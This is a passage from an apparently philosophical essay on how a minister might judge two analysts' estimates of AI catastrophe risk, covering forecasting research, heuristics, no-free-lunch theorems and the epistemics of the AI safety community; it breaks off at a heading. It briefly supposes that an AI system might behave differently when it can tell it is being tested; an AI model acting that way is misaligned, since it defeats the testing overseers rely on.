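If the minister knew only that Ben was more open-minded than Ana, she should be about 53% confident that he was the better forecaster on questions like these. Two other measures of open-mindedness, one a single question about whether a person thinks more like a fox or a hedgehog, had no significant relation to accuracy. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, questionnaire scores no longer significantly improved predictions of accuracy, though they had a small effect in a fuller statistical model.

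The true effect of open-mindedness is probably somewhat larger. Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire and the accuracy scores raises the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.13. The forecasters also averaged 5.9 out of 7 for open-mindedness, presumably because dogmatic people seldom volunteer to have their predictions scored for two years. The study therefore included few dogmatic people and cannot show how badly they would have done.

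People's behavior predicted their accuracy better than their traits did, which is encouraging for responsibilists, who care about how people inquire. But the strongest predictor, the number of forecasts per question, does not quite measure care, because someone can re-enter the same number every week without reconsidering it. In a study of more than 400,000 forecasts from the same project, Atanasov and his colleagues separated how often people updated from how far they moved their forecasts and how often they merely restated them (Atanasov 2021).

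Updating also helps mainly because news arrives as a question nears its end. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. Any estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is closer to a first forecast than to a last one. Updating, the most useful habit in the tournament, may therefore be of little use to Ana and Ben for decades.

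Past accuracy is a better guide than any of these traits. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had answered only about 15 questions each. Over the remaining questions, the two groups differed in accuracy by more than half a standard deviation.

Later work supports this. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill and sorted them into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as updating, tests of intelligence and thinking style, and expertise. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) also call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy.

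Short tests are useful when no past scores exist. Before a forecasting tournament, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*) gave volunteers a set of tests that took 51 minutes on average. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The minister could give Ana and Ben the same tests this afternoon, and the results would be modest evidence of their general forecasting ability.

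Some of the habits that make forecasters accurate can be taught. The evidence for this is stronger than a correlation because the project assigned people to training at random. *Developing expert political judgment*, by Chang, Chen and colleagues, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and historical trends and warned them against wishful thinking. The warning would have been useful to the shipowner, but the advice about past cases is harder to follow when a risk has no precedent.

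All these studies used questions whose answers could be checked. The researchers knew how many objects were on the screen and who had won each football game, and the tournament's questions closed within about 14 months. The studies are good evidence that open-minded, hard-working people are somewhat more accurate when facts are available and mostly point in the right direction. Nobody has tested whether this holds for questions like the one about AI. *Forecasting methodology*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the things associated with good forecasting, and neither analyst has a track record in that domain.

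### The conscientious crank

Edith, a hypothetical retired engineer, has spent twelve years studying the risk from AI. She keeps careful notes, answers every letter and corrects her arithmetic when someone finds a slip. She scores each AI company on a dozen qualities of her own choosing, multiplies the scores, and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 85%. Her formula is worthless, yet she seems to have every trait that responsibilists admire, and a standard that ranks her above Ana looks absurd.

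A responsibilist can reply that Edith is not really conscientious. In Clifford's second story, agitators on an island sincerely accuse a religious minority of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the agitators could easily have found the evidence themselves if they had inquired fairly. Clifford held that they had no right to their belief, and would have had none even if the charges had proved true. Similarly, Edith may have worked hard at everything except showing her formula to someone who could say what was wrong with it.

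That reply is sound as long as critics can identify the fault without knowing the answer. Failing to ask a statistician, for example, is a fault in how someone inquired. But a responsibilist who argues that she must have been careless because 85% is ridiculous has started judging people by whether their conclusions are true.

Some cranks may have no such fault. Brogaard explains that Aristotle thought people acquire intellectual virtues mainly through teaching, because reaching the truth in a discipline takes knowledge of what others have already found. Edith may have no access to such teaching and not know that she needs it. Baehr would then have to give her credit for her efforts, but Zagzebski would give her none, because she requires reliable success. We can agree with Baehr about Edith's character and still not want the minister to use her number. Effort was also a poor substitute for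 method in the tournament, where the number of questions people attempted had no significant relation to their accuracy.

The minister can ask Edith to apply the formula to the railways, aviation and nuclear power, using only what people knew when each was new. If it gives an 85% chance of catastrophe for all three, that would count against the formula, however diligent her notes are. Her response would also be evidence of her character, since a conscientious person would doubt the formula, while a crank would probably adjust it by adding a thirteenth quality. Passing the test would not show that the formula works for AI. The minister should test Ben's methods in the same way.

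### Are intellectual traits stable enough to judge?

Epistemic situationists doubt that many people have traits like open-mindedness. Philosophers such as John Doris and Gilbert Harman had argued that circumstances explain behaviour better than moral character does, and epistemic situationists extend this argument to thinking. Trivial circumstances do affect judgement. People are more likely to accept a written claim when it is easy to read, they find fast speakers more credible, and they judge distances worse when they are tired. Mark Alfano concludes that we can expect people to have at most narrow traits, such as being open-minded in one kind of setting and in a good mood.

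Carter and Gordon reply that even if open-mindedness is rare, it may be as valuable as we thought, just as wisdom would be. They add that Alfano's examples do not concern open-mindedness in particular, and that he sets the standard very high. He thinks someone who is thorough in 80% of her inquiries is hardly thorough, and he treats open-mindedness the same way. They point to Ted Williams, perhaps the best hitter in baseball history, who got a hit in about a third of his attempts. How consistent a person must be depends on what others manage, and someone who considered opposing views four times out of five would be unusually open-minded.

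Forecasters' accuracy in the tournament was stable, with an internal consistency of 0.88, where 0 would mean that a person's scores on different questions were unrelated. Those who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. This is evidence for the kind of abilities reliabilists admire, and only indirectly for character traits.

Circumstances mattered about as much as the traits the researchers measured. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, while two conditions the researchers assigned, training and working in a team, had a correlation of 0.34.

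If intellectual traits are narrow, Ben's carefulness in his earlier work is weak evidence that he is careful about AI, just as Ana's scores on parliamentary bills are weak evidence about her 0.4% estimate. The minister would do better to look at how each of them handled this question, including which objections they looked for and what they did when they found a good one. She can also change the circumstances, for instance by giving Ana a month instead of an hour and assigning a colleague to disagree with her.

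## When do reasoning methods that worked before fail in a new environment?

If the minister gives Ana a month instead of an hour, she will probably spend it applying the habits that earned her good scores, such as looking up how often similar things have happened. Those habits suit parliamentary bills but may not suit AI. Psychologists who study ecological rationality hold that a reasoning method is good or bad only relative to the environment it is used in. Reliabilists can agree, but they then need a way to tell whether a method fits an environment nobody has seen.

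### Simple rules and where they work

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, who argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning they choose an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. Someone buying a house might decide what would be good enough and take the first one that qualifies. Psychologists call shortcuts like this heuristics. Simon attributed them partly to the limits of the human mind and partly to the nature of the task. Chess, for example, has a best line of play, but no person or computer can find it.

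Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues studied which heuristics suit which environments. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player catches a high ball. He fixes his eyes on it and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He reaches the right spot without calculating speed, wind or spin, but the method works only if the ball is already high in the air.

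Some heuristics ignore evidence that a careful person might feel obliged to use. Someone who tallies counts the clues on each side and gives them all equal weight. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 comparisons between tallying and multiple regression, which estimates from past data how much weight each clue deserves. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the past data better, but tallying predicted new cases better on average. "Take-the-best", in which a person decides by the most reliable clue that favours one option and ignores the rest, also predicted new cases better than regression on average. It used an average of 2.4 clues, while the other two methods used 7.7.

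### Why a biased method can be more accurate

Statisticians explain such results by splitting the average squared error of a method's predictions into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three analysts apply the same method to different samples of evidence. With a rigid method they all get 9. The bias is the gap between their average answer and the truth, which is 1. The variance is the spread of their answers around their own average, which is 0, so the error is 1² + 0 = 1. With a more flexible method they get 7, 10 and 13. Their average is exactly right, so the bias is 0, but the variance is (3² + 0² + 3²)/3 = 6. The rigid method is never right, yet its error is a sixth as large. (Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove, and the example leaves it out.)

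Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves matched those days better, but a fairly simple curve made the best predictions for other days. The most complex curves did worse because they also followed chance ups and downs in the sample.

Ben's detailed picture of how AI might develop, which he built over two years, is like the flexible method. He may have less bias than Ana but more variance. The minister could check the variance without waiting for an outcome by asking ten analysts to apply Ben's method to different halves of the evidence. If their estimates ran from 0.1% to 40%, she would know the method was unstable. She could not check the bias this way, because she would need to know the true probability. Ten people who all said 0.4% out of habit would have no variance, but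 their estimate could still be biased.

### Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Google's engineers once tried to estimate the spread of flu in the United States from Google searches. They chose 45 variables from 50 million queries and trained a model on data from 2003 to 2007 to predict the share of doctor visits that were for flu. In tests on data from 2007 and 2008, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

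Google Flu Trends, which used search data to estimate doctor visits for flu, missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google had trained the model on years when flu was common in winter and rare in summer, and this outbreak did not follow that pattern. Engineers then increased the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 weeks out of 108, perhaps because people who had read about flu in the news were searching out of curiosity. Google shut the project down in 2015.

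*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares Google's predictions with a rule called the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. These results rely on final official figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures that officials first published, the rule's error was still lower, at 0.27 compared with Google's 0.42.

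Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, thinks the recency heuristic won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity has little to do with it. Suppose the usual share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5%. A model that fitted the old level will be about 3 points too low every week until someone notices and updates it. The heuristic is 3 points too low once, then starts from the new level.

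The recency heuristic's forecast is last week's figure, so it includes last week's random noise. If the noise has variance σ² and the jump has size *d*, the average squared error in the weeks after the jump is σ² + *d*² for the old model and 2σ² for the heuristic. The heuristic therefore does better whenever the jump is larger than σ, but if there is no jump, its squared error is twice the old model's. It also fails in a growing epidemic. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number.

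In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that complex models can do better in stable conditions. They also slightly reduced their own rule's average error, to 0.17, by adding 44% of the latest weekly change to each forecast.

This case helps Ana less than it may seem to. The recency heuristic copes with surprises it doesn't predict because a new official figure corrects it every week. With AI catastrophe, the first correction to the "no change" rule that did better than individual participants in the forecasting tournament would be the catastrophe itself.

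### When to trust experience

Ana or Ben might say they are relying on experience and not on any rule. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

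Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things people can notice and what happens next, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they could not explain how they knew. Kahneman and Klein would not trust a trader's hunch about a share price, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

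The table applies these conditions, with the second split into its parts.

| Requirement | A nurse judging infection | Ana judging a bill | Ana or Ben judging AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cues | Yes, similar signs recur in many infants | Mostly, since party positions and timetables are informative | Unknown, because no catastrophe has shown which signs come before one |
| Long practice | Many infants | Hundreds of questions | No cases |
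| Rapid feedback | Blood tests soon follow | Usually within months | Perhaps not for decades |
| Clear feedback | The infant has an infection or does not | The bill passes or fails | A safe year fits both estimates |

Neither analyst has had the required practice and feedback, and nobody knows whether useful cues exist. Kahneman and Klein are more pessimistic, and consider long-term forecasting of political events impossible because large-scale history is too complex. To illustrate, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their main evidence is Tetlock's study of political experts, which had too few long-range results to show that the task is impossible.

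Ben could practice on smaller questions, such as how new AI systems will misbehave in tests, where he would find out within weeks whether he was right. He might become good at these predictions. But Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy.

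Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. With AI, the greater danger is that accurate warnings will seem mistaken. If Ben's warnings led governments to take precautions that worked, no catastrophe would follow and people might conclude that he had been wrong.

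Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and explicit reasoning can sometimes work without practice. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing had never landed anyone there, but they could rely on laws of motion that others had tested many times. Ben has no comparably good theory of advanced AI.

A statistical rule would not solve the problem either. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, such rules predicted better than professionals in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Their main advantage is consistency. But according to Kahneman and Klein, a rule needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. None of these is available for predicting an AI catastrophe.

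### Why records and careful habits may not carry over

Chess masters who glance at a board from a real game remember it far better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Larrick and Feiler (2015) use this finding in *Expertise in Decision Making* to explain why expertise in one field seldom helps in another. For a reliabilist, Ana's record may be like the masters' memory for real games, because her competence depends partly on what Sosa calls her situation.

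Responsibilists have a similar problem, because habits that count as careful in one environment can cause errors in another. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Some of them first read a list of every feature in the photograph. Working from a complete list sounds conscientious, and it made junior doctors more accurate. It made family practitioners and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it disrupted how they normally picked out the features that mattered.

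Even taking into account how common something is can mislead if that frequency has changed. Suppose a test for a disease is right 80% of the time and 10% of patients have the disease. A patient who tests positive then has only a 31% chance of having it. A doctor who takes this into account and always gives the likelier diagnosis will call everyone healthy and be right 90% of the time. A colleague who always believes the test will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to 50% before anyone updates the figures. The first doctor, still relying on the old 10%, is now right only half the time, while her colleague is still right 80% of the time. Todd and Goodie, in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, investigated whether a rule that ignores how common events are could match the usual statistical standard when those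 frequencies keep changing, and this example shows how it could.

Ana's habit of looking up past frequencies is like the first doctor's. It is excellent as long as the frequencies stay the same, and the dispute about AI is largely about whether they will.

A responsibilist can reply that a conscientious person asks whether her habits suit the case in front of her, as Clifford's shipowner should have asked whether his ship's past voyages were still evidence that it was safe. So we could fairly blame Ana if she never considered whether AI might differ from her usual subjects. The "premortem" that Kahneman and Klein recommend could prompt her to consider it. A team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Ana could imagine that her 0.4% had turned out to be far too low, and list the reasons.

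But it may not be possible to tell whether a method suits its environment. Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, raise the problem of how to describe an environment's structure. Researchers know some conditions in which tallying does well, such as when the outcome is hard to predict and there are few past cases compared with the number of clues. AI catastrophe seems to meet these conditions, but someone who tallies still has to know which way each clue points. If AI companies double their spending on safety, the risk may be falling, or the companies may have seen something alarming. Past cases would normally show which, but there are none for AI catastrophe.

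### Can a method work everywhere?

If nobody knows what the new environment will be like, it seems sensible to choose a method that works fairly well in many environments. The main objection to this strategy comes from the "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning, which David Wolpert set out in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, introduce the idea with the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings. Before each breakfast, she predicts from the previous days whether it will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Her predictions can be right or wrong in eight patterns, and for any method she uses, each pattern corresponds to exactly one sequence. If she predicts "tasty" on the first day and is wrong, the oatmeal was not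 tasty, and this determines what her method predicts for the second day. So every method is right on all three days in one sequence, on two days in three sequences, on one day in three sequences, and on no days in one. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

The theorem for classification is more general. Suppose there are finitely many possible cases, each with one of two labels, and we measure a method's error as the share of labels it gets wrong. If we average over every possible labelling of the cases with equal weight, every learning method has an expected error of exactly one half on cases outside its training data.

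In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares a scientist who chooses the method that did best on data it had not been trained on with one who chooses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. By the same reasoning, a minister who always hired the adviser with the worst track record would do no worse, averaged over all logically possible worlds, than one who always hired the adviser with the best.

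No minister should give every possible labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because after any number of examples, each possible label for the next one is still equally likely. Wolpert replies that he isn't recommending this assumption, but that anyone who prefers one method to another must be assuming something about which problems the world contains. Scientists assume that methods which predicted well before will go on doing so. Hardly anyone disputes this assumption, although nobody has managed to state it precisely.

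Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a weaker result that doesn't require weighting all situations equally. For any method that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This rules out a method that is robust in every environment. A method can still be robust across a limited range of environments, but someone has to choose that range.

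Suppose a forecaster using Ana's method would typically be off by 1 point if the world carried on much as before and by 10 points if AI brought upheaval, while one using Ben's method would be off by 4 points and 5 points. If *u* is the probability of upheaval, the expected errors are 1 + 9*u* for Ana's method and 4 + *u* for Ben's, so Ana's is better on average unless *u* is above 37.5%. Ben's method is more robust in the sense that its worst-case error is smaller, and choosing it for that reason may be wise when the stakes are high, but this does not show that its estimates are more likely to be accurate. To judge that, the minister needs a view about how likely upheaval is, which is much of what Ana and Ben disagree about.

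*A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume’s Problem of Induction* summarises a strategy, proposed by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, that does not require choosing a range of environments. A "meta-inductivist" follows whichever of the prediction methods available to her have done best so far. Schurz showed that some strategies of this kind do approximately as well as the best available method in any possible world. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), he insists that the approach does not depend on any particular assumption about which worlds are likely. It is also compatible with Wolpert's theorem, because in a world of coin tosses both the best available method and the meta-inductivist can expect to be right only half the time.

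This is the strongest case for trusting track records, but it relies on having scores to compare. No method has a track record on AI catastrophe, so the minister could not apply this argument to that risk. She could follow whichever method had done best on other questions, but she would be assuming that success carries over, which is what she wanted to find out.

### Breaking the question into familiar parts

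Ben might avoid needing a method that works everywhere by dividing the question into smaller ones that people already know how to answer. He could reach his 3% by multiplying three probabilities: a 50% chance that someone will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe this century, a 30% chance that its developers will then miss a dangerous fault, and a 20% chance that nobody will then contain the damage in time (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03). He can find relevant records for some of these steps. Regulators know how often manufacturers of cars, aircraft and medicines have missed serious faults, and governments have long experience of containing disasters.

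It is hard to tell which parts are really familiar. Testing an AI system seems similar to testing a drug, but an AI system might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested, which a drug can't do. Fractionated expertise makes such differences easy to miss. An engineer who has spent years finding faults in aircraft may find the question about AI familiar and have no way to notice where her experience stops applying.

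Ben can partly test whether a method that worked elsewhere will work for AI. Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish out-of-sample prediction, where new cases come from the same population as the old ones, from out-of-population prediction, where they come from a different one. Forecasters who do well at the first often do badly at the second. Ben could develop a way of estimating missed faults from aircraft records and then try it on medicines and cars. If it failed there, he should not use it for AI. If it worked, he would have some reason to trust it, though none of those products can recognise a test, as an AI system might.

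Even when each step is familiar, small errors can compound. If each of Ben's three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be anywhere from 0.375% to 24%, a range that includes Ana's estimate. Independent errors would partly cancel, making a typical range about 0.9% to 10%. But one mistaken assumption, such as how quickly AI will improve, could push all three probabilities in the same direction. Adding more steps would make the analysis look more thorough but give Ben more numbers to get wrong, much like adding bends to the curve for London's temperatures. He might also leave out a route to catastrophe, which would make his total too low even if he estimated the rest correctly.

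The steps may also affect one another in ways that do not show up in the separate records. Manufacturers often contain a fault by recalling the product, which works because cars and medicines spread slowly enough for someone to act. Software can spread around the world in hours. Ben could ask an engineer how often companies miss faults and an emergency planner how often governments contain disasters, but neither would have experience with a fault that left so little time to respond.

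## Should we judge individual reasoners or their research community?

The engineer and the emergency planner whom Ben might consult each have only part of the evidence. If anyone has enough to estimate the risk from AI, it may be only a group of such people. Boaz Miller argues in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community* that much ordinary knowledge is also held by groups, because we take it from experts whose evidence we never see.

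Miller's example is a newspaper headline from November 1919 announcing that Arthur Eddington's measurements during a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity. He imagines two readers, Jekyll and Hyde, who see the headline in different possible worlds and believe it. In Jekyll's world, Eddington's team did the work properly. In Hyde's world, Eddington discarded photographs that favoured Newton, without a scientific reason. Miller thinks Hyde's world is ours, though at least one scholar has defended Eddington. Both readers are right and have the same evidence, but Miller holds that only Jekyll knows the theory is true, because only his community had good grounds for it.

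The minister is in the same position when she reads a report on AI catastrophe. Even if its author was careful, she also needs to know how other people gathered and checked the evidence behind it.

### Social reliabilism

Goldman's original theory was about processes in one person's head. He later judged institutions, practices and communities by the same test, which is how well they lead people to true beliefs. Goldman (2004) recommends this approach in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, partly because knowledge and ignorance affect so much of practical life. Suppose a journal asks a second laboratory to repeat every surprising experiment before publication. A social reliabilist would call the rule good if it leaves readers with more true beliefs and fewer false ones, even if the editors adopted it only to avoid embarrassment.

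The minister has more cases to draw on if she judges practices rather than people. Nobody can count Ben's successes at foreseeing catastrophe, but scientists in many fields have repeated one another's experiments, so we can find out what repetition achieves. She would still have to assume that repetition works as well in research on AI risk, where nobody can run the experiment that matters most.

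In 2014 Goldman extended reliabilism to the beliefs of groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains, he treated a group's belief much like a conclusion a person infers, with the members' beliefs as inputs. For the group's belief to be justified, the process that forms it must usually produce true beliefs when the members' own beliefs are justified. Majority voting can be such a process. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if members judge independently and each is more than 50% likely to be right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Nobody knows whether experts on AI catastrophe are more or less than 50% likely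 to be right.

The result can also depend on what the group votes on. Suppose a panel of three thinks a catastrophe will happen only if someone builds very powerful AI and its makers then lose control of it. One member expects both. Another expects powerful AI but thinks its makers will control it. The third thinks its makers would lose control but doubts that anyone will build it. The panel votes two to one for each condition, and two to one against the catastrophe. Philosophers of law call this the doctrinal paradox. The chair could get either verdict by choosing whether the panel votes on the conditions or on the catastrophe itself.

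Jennifer Lackey rejects Goldman's account. She argues that a group's belief is justified only if it would survive the members fully disclosing their relevant evidence and discussing it rationally. The minister can apply this test, at least roughly, by asking each panel member what they know that the others haven't heard.

### Good researchers, bad group

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue that standards for individuals and standards for groups are logically independent, so rational individuals can form an irrational group and vice versa. They support this with a model of scientists who learn from one another.

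In each round of the model, every researcher chooses one of several methods and gets a better or worse result. Each method has a fixed chance of success that nobody knows. A researcher sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and follows a rule for choosing her next method based on those results. The rule succeeds if her chance of choosing the best method approaches 100% as the rounds go on.

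Suppose Mia tests AI systems for hidden faults. Method A finds a fault 50% of the time and method B 60%. If she tries each once and then always uses whichever has the better record, there is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance that A succeeds and B fails. She will then never try B again, because A's observed success rate will stay above zero and B's will stay at zero.

She does better if she sometimes experiments, for example by picking a method at random with probability 1/*n* in round *n* and otherwise using the one with the better record. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps returning to B until its advantage shows. Working alone, she will eventually settle on B.

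Tom joins Mia, and they share their results. Each experiments less as other people's evidence comes in, making their *n*th choice at random with probability 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of results a researcher sees for each one they produce. When Mia worked alone, *k* was 1. For the pair, it is 2. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, each of them will make fewer than two random choices on average, even in an endless career. If B starts badly, they may both use A forever.

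Researchers who might fail alone can also succeed as a group. Suppose Mia favours method A and Tom favours method B, which is better. In round *n*, each uses their favourite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise uses the method with the better record. Alone, Mia might never give B a proper trial. When they work together, Tom tries B enough for both of them to end up using it nearly all the time. But individual and group standards are not entirely independent. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also found that if everyone in a group uses rules that find the best method whatever their colleagues do, the group will succeed as well.

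A responsibilist would probably not call Mia's attachment to A open-minded, yet a community may need a few people like her. This is some reason to want both an Ana and a Ben. But Mia and Tom get a result every round, unlike Ana and Ben, who never get one. Success in the model is also guaranteed only in the long run. After 1,000 rounds, Tom will have chosen B out of loyalty only seven or eight times on average, which is slow if a catastrophe might come first.

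In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) accept the thesis but doubt that it explains the success of many real groups. It is unsurprising that sensible people sometimes do badly together, because nobody is coordinating them. But it would be a strange coincidence if people's mistakes regularly helped the group, so Rich and Liu would first look for a reason why the apparent mistake is rational.

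Their main example is the information cascade, in which people see what others chose but not why. Suppose 100 analysts announce one after another whether AI is safe, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two both say "safe", the third should agree even if her own evidence points to danger, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. The group ends up wrong about 16% of the time, whereas a majority in a secret ballot would almost never be wrong.

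In experiments, many people stick to their own evidence anyway, which helps the group. The usual verdict is that they are irrational, but Rich and Liu compare them to people who cooperate even though it leaves them worse off, behaviour for which economists and biologists have found many rational explanations. Rich and Liu's doubts make it harder for any research community to excuse its dogmatists by appealing to the model. To do so, the community would have to show that other members actually test the dogmatists' ideas, as Mia and Tom test each other's.

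### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. A researcher who judges for herself has a 60% chance of warning the minister if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low, so her warning is three times as likely if the risk is high. One warning should raise the minister's confidence that the risk is high from 10% to 25%, and four independent warnings, which multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, should raise it to 90%.

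But suppose the four are a teacher and three former students. If the students always repeat what the teacher says, four warnings give no more evidence than one, and the minister should stay at 25%. If each student repeats him half the time and otherwise judges for herself, then when he warns, she will warn too 80% of the time if the risk is high and 60% if it is low. Each student's warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and all four warnings should leave the minister at about 44%.

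A student who contradicts her teacher must have judged for herself, so a minister should give her view as much weight as a stranger's, as long as she gains nothing by disagreeing. The same applies to a safety researcher who comes to think the risk is small and to a sceptical professor who becomes alarmed.

These figures assume that the students copy blindly. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deferring to a colleague from being convinced by her reasons after checking them. If the students checked the teacher's argument before accepting it, their agreement is worth more than the figures imply.

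Wright also found a flaw in a proof by Finnur Dellsén, who argued that agreement among more independent experts is always a better sign of truth, other things being equal. Dellsén assumed that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But less independent groups agree more often overall, so his assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, agreement in the less independent group is the better sign of truth.

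Wright thinks independence is valuable because it exposes claims to more critical viewpoints, which makes a group less likely to accept false ones. Ten identical experts working separately would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. People who learned the same skills from the same teachers come close to that.

### What the minister can check

The minister can look for the following features today, without waiting for an outcome.

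| Feature | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Independence of sources | Whether members' conclusions go back to the same few papers, teachers or data |
| Diversity of approach | Whether people with different training have worked on the question |
| Open criticism | Whether members read and answer critics from outside |
| Correction of error | Whether anyone repeats important results, and whether people withdraw claims that fail |
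| Funding | Who pays, and what the payer stands to lose from an unwelcome answer |
| Selection of members | Who joins, who leaves, and whether their opinion on the question decides it |

As with the tests for individuals, a reliabilist values these features only if they lead to truth. A responsibilist can value some of them for their own sake, since a community that ignores its critics is failing to inquire properly even if it is right. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. He claims that following the code would make the research easier for outsiders to inspect and contest, not that it would show an AI system to be safe.

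### Safety researchers and companies

Many AI safety researchers have links to effective altruism, which was well represented among the experts in the forecasting tournament. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a single community sustained partly by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student can become concerned about AI safety in a reading group, get career advice from people who share that concern, and find research topics on their forums.

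Funding also circulates within the same community. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so its funding does not always prevent criticism. To join the Alignment Forum, where some safety researchers publish, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Researchers defend these arrangements because they are fast, while even a quick conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Transformer also credits the forums with detailed discussion that traditional venues rarely offer.

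Outside checks seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously. With so small a sample, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the coding himself and has no comparable figures for other fields. Still, we would expect this pattern from conscientious people whose community gives them little reason to check one another's work. Models of scientific credit in the Stanford Encyclopedia article suggest that one cause is that researchers earn credit for being first and little for repeating someone else's experiment.

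Company laboratories have better access to the most advanced systems but less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. These accounts come from former staff of a single company. If they are typical, the minister should not be reassured when a company publishes few alarming results.

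Employees may talk more freely among themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone from the leading companies said they regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself and that their leaders encouraged it. Transformer suggests that warnings can also serve a company, because its leaders can argue that they must build dangerous technology before someone worse does. So the minister can't just assume that companies understate the risk and correct for it.

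### Academics and critics

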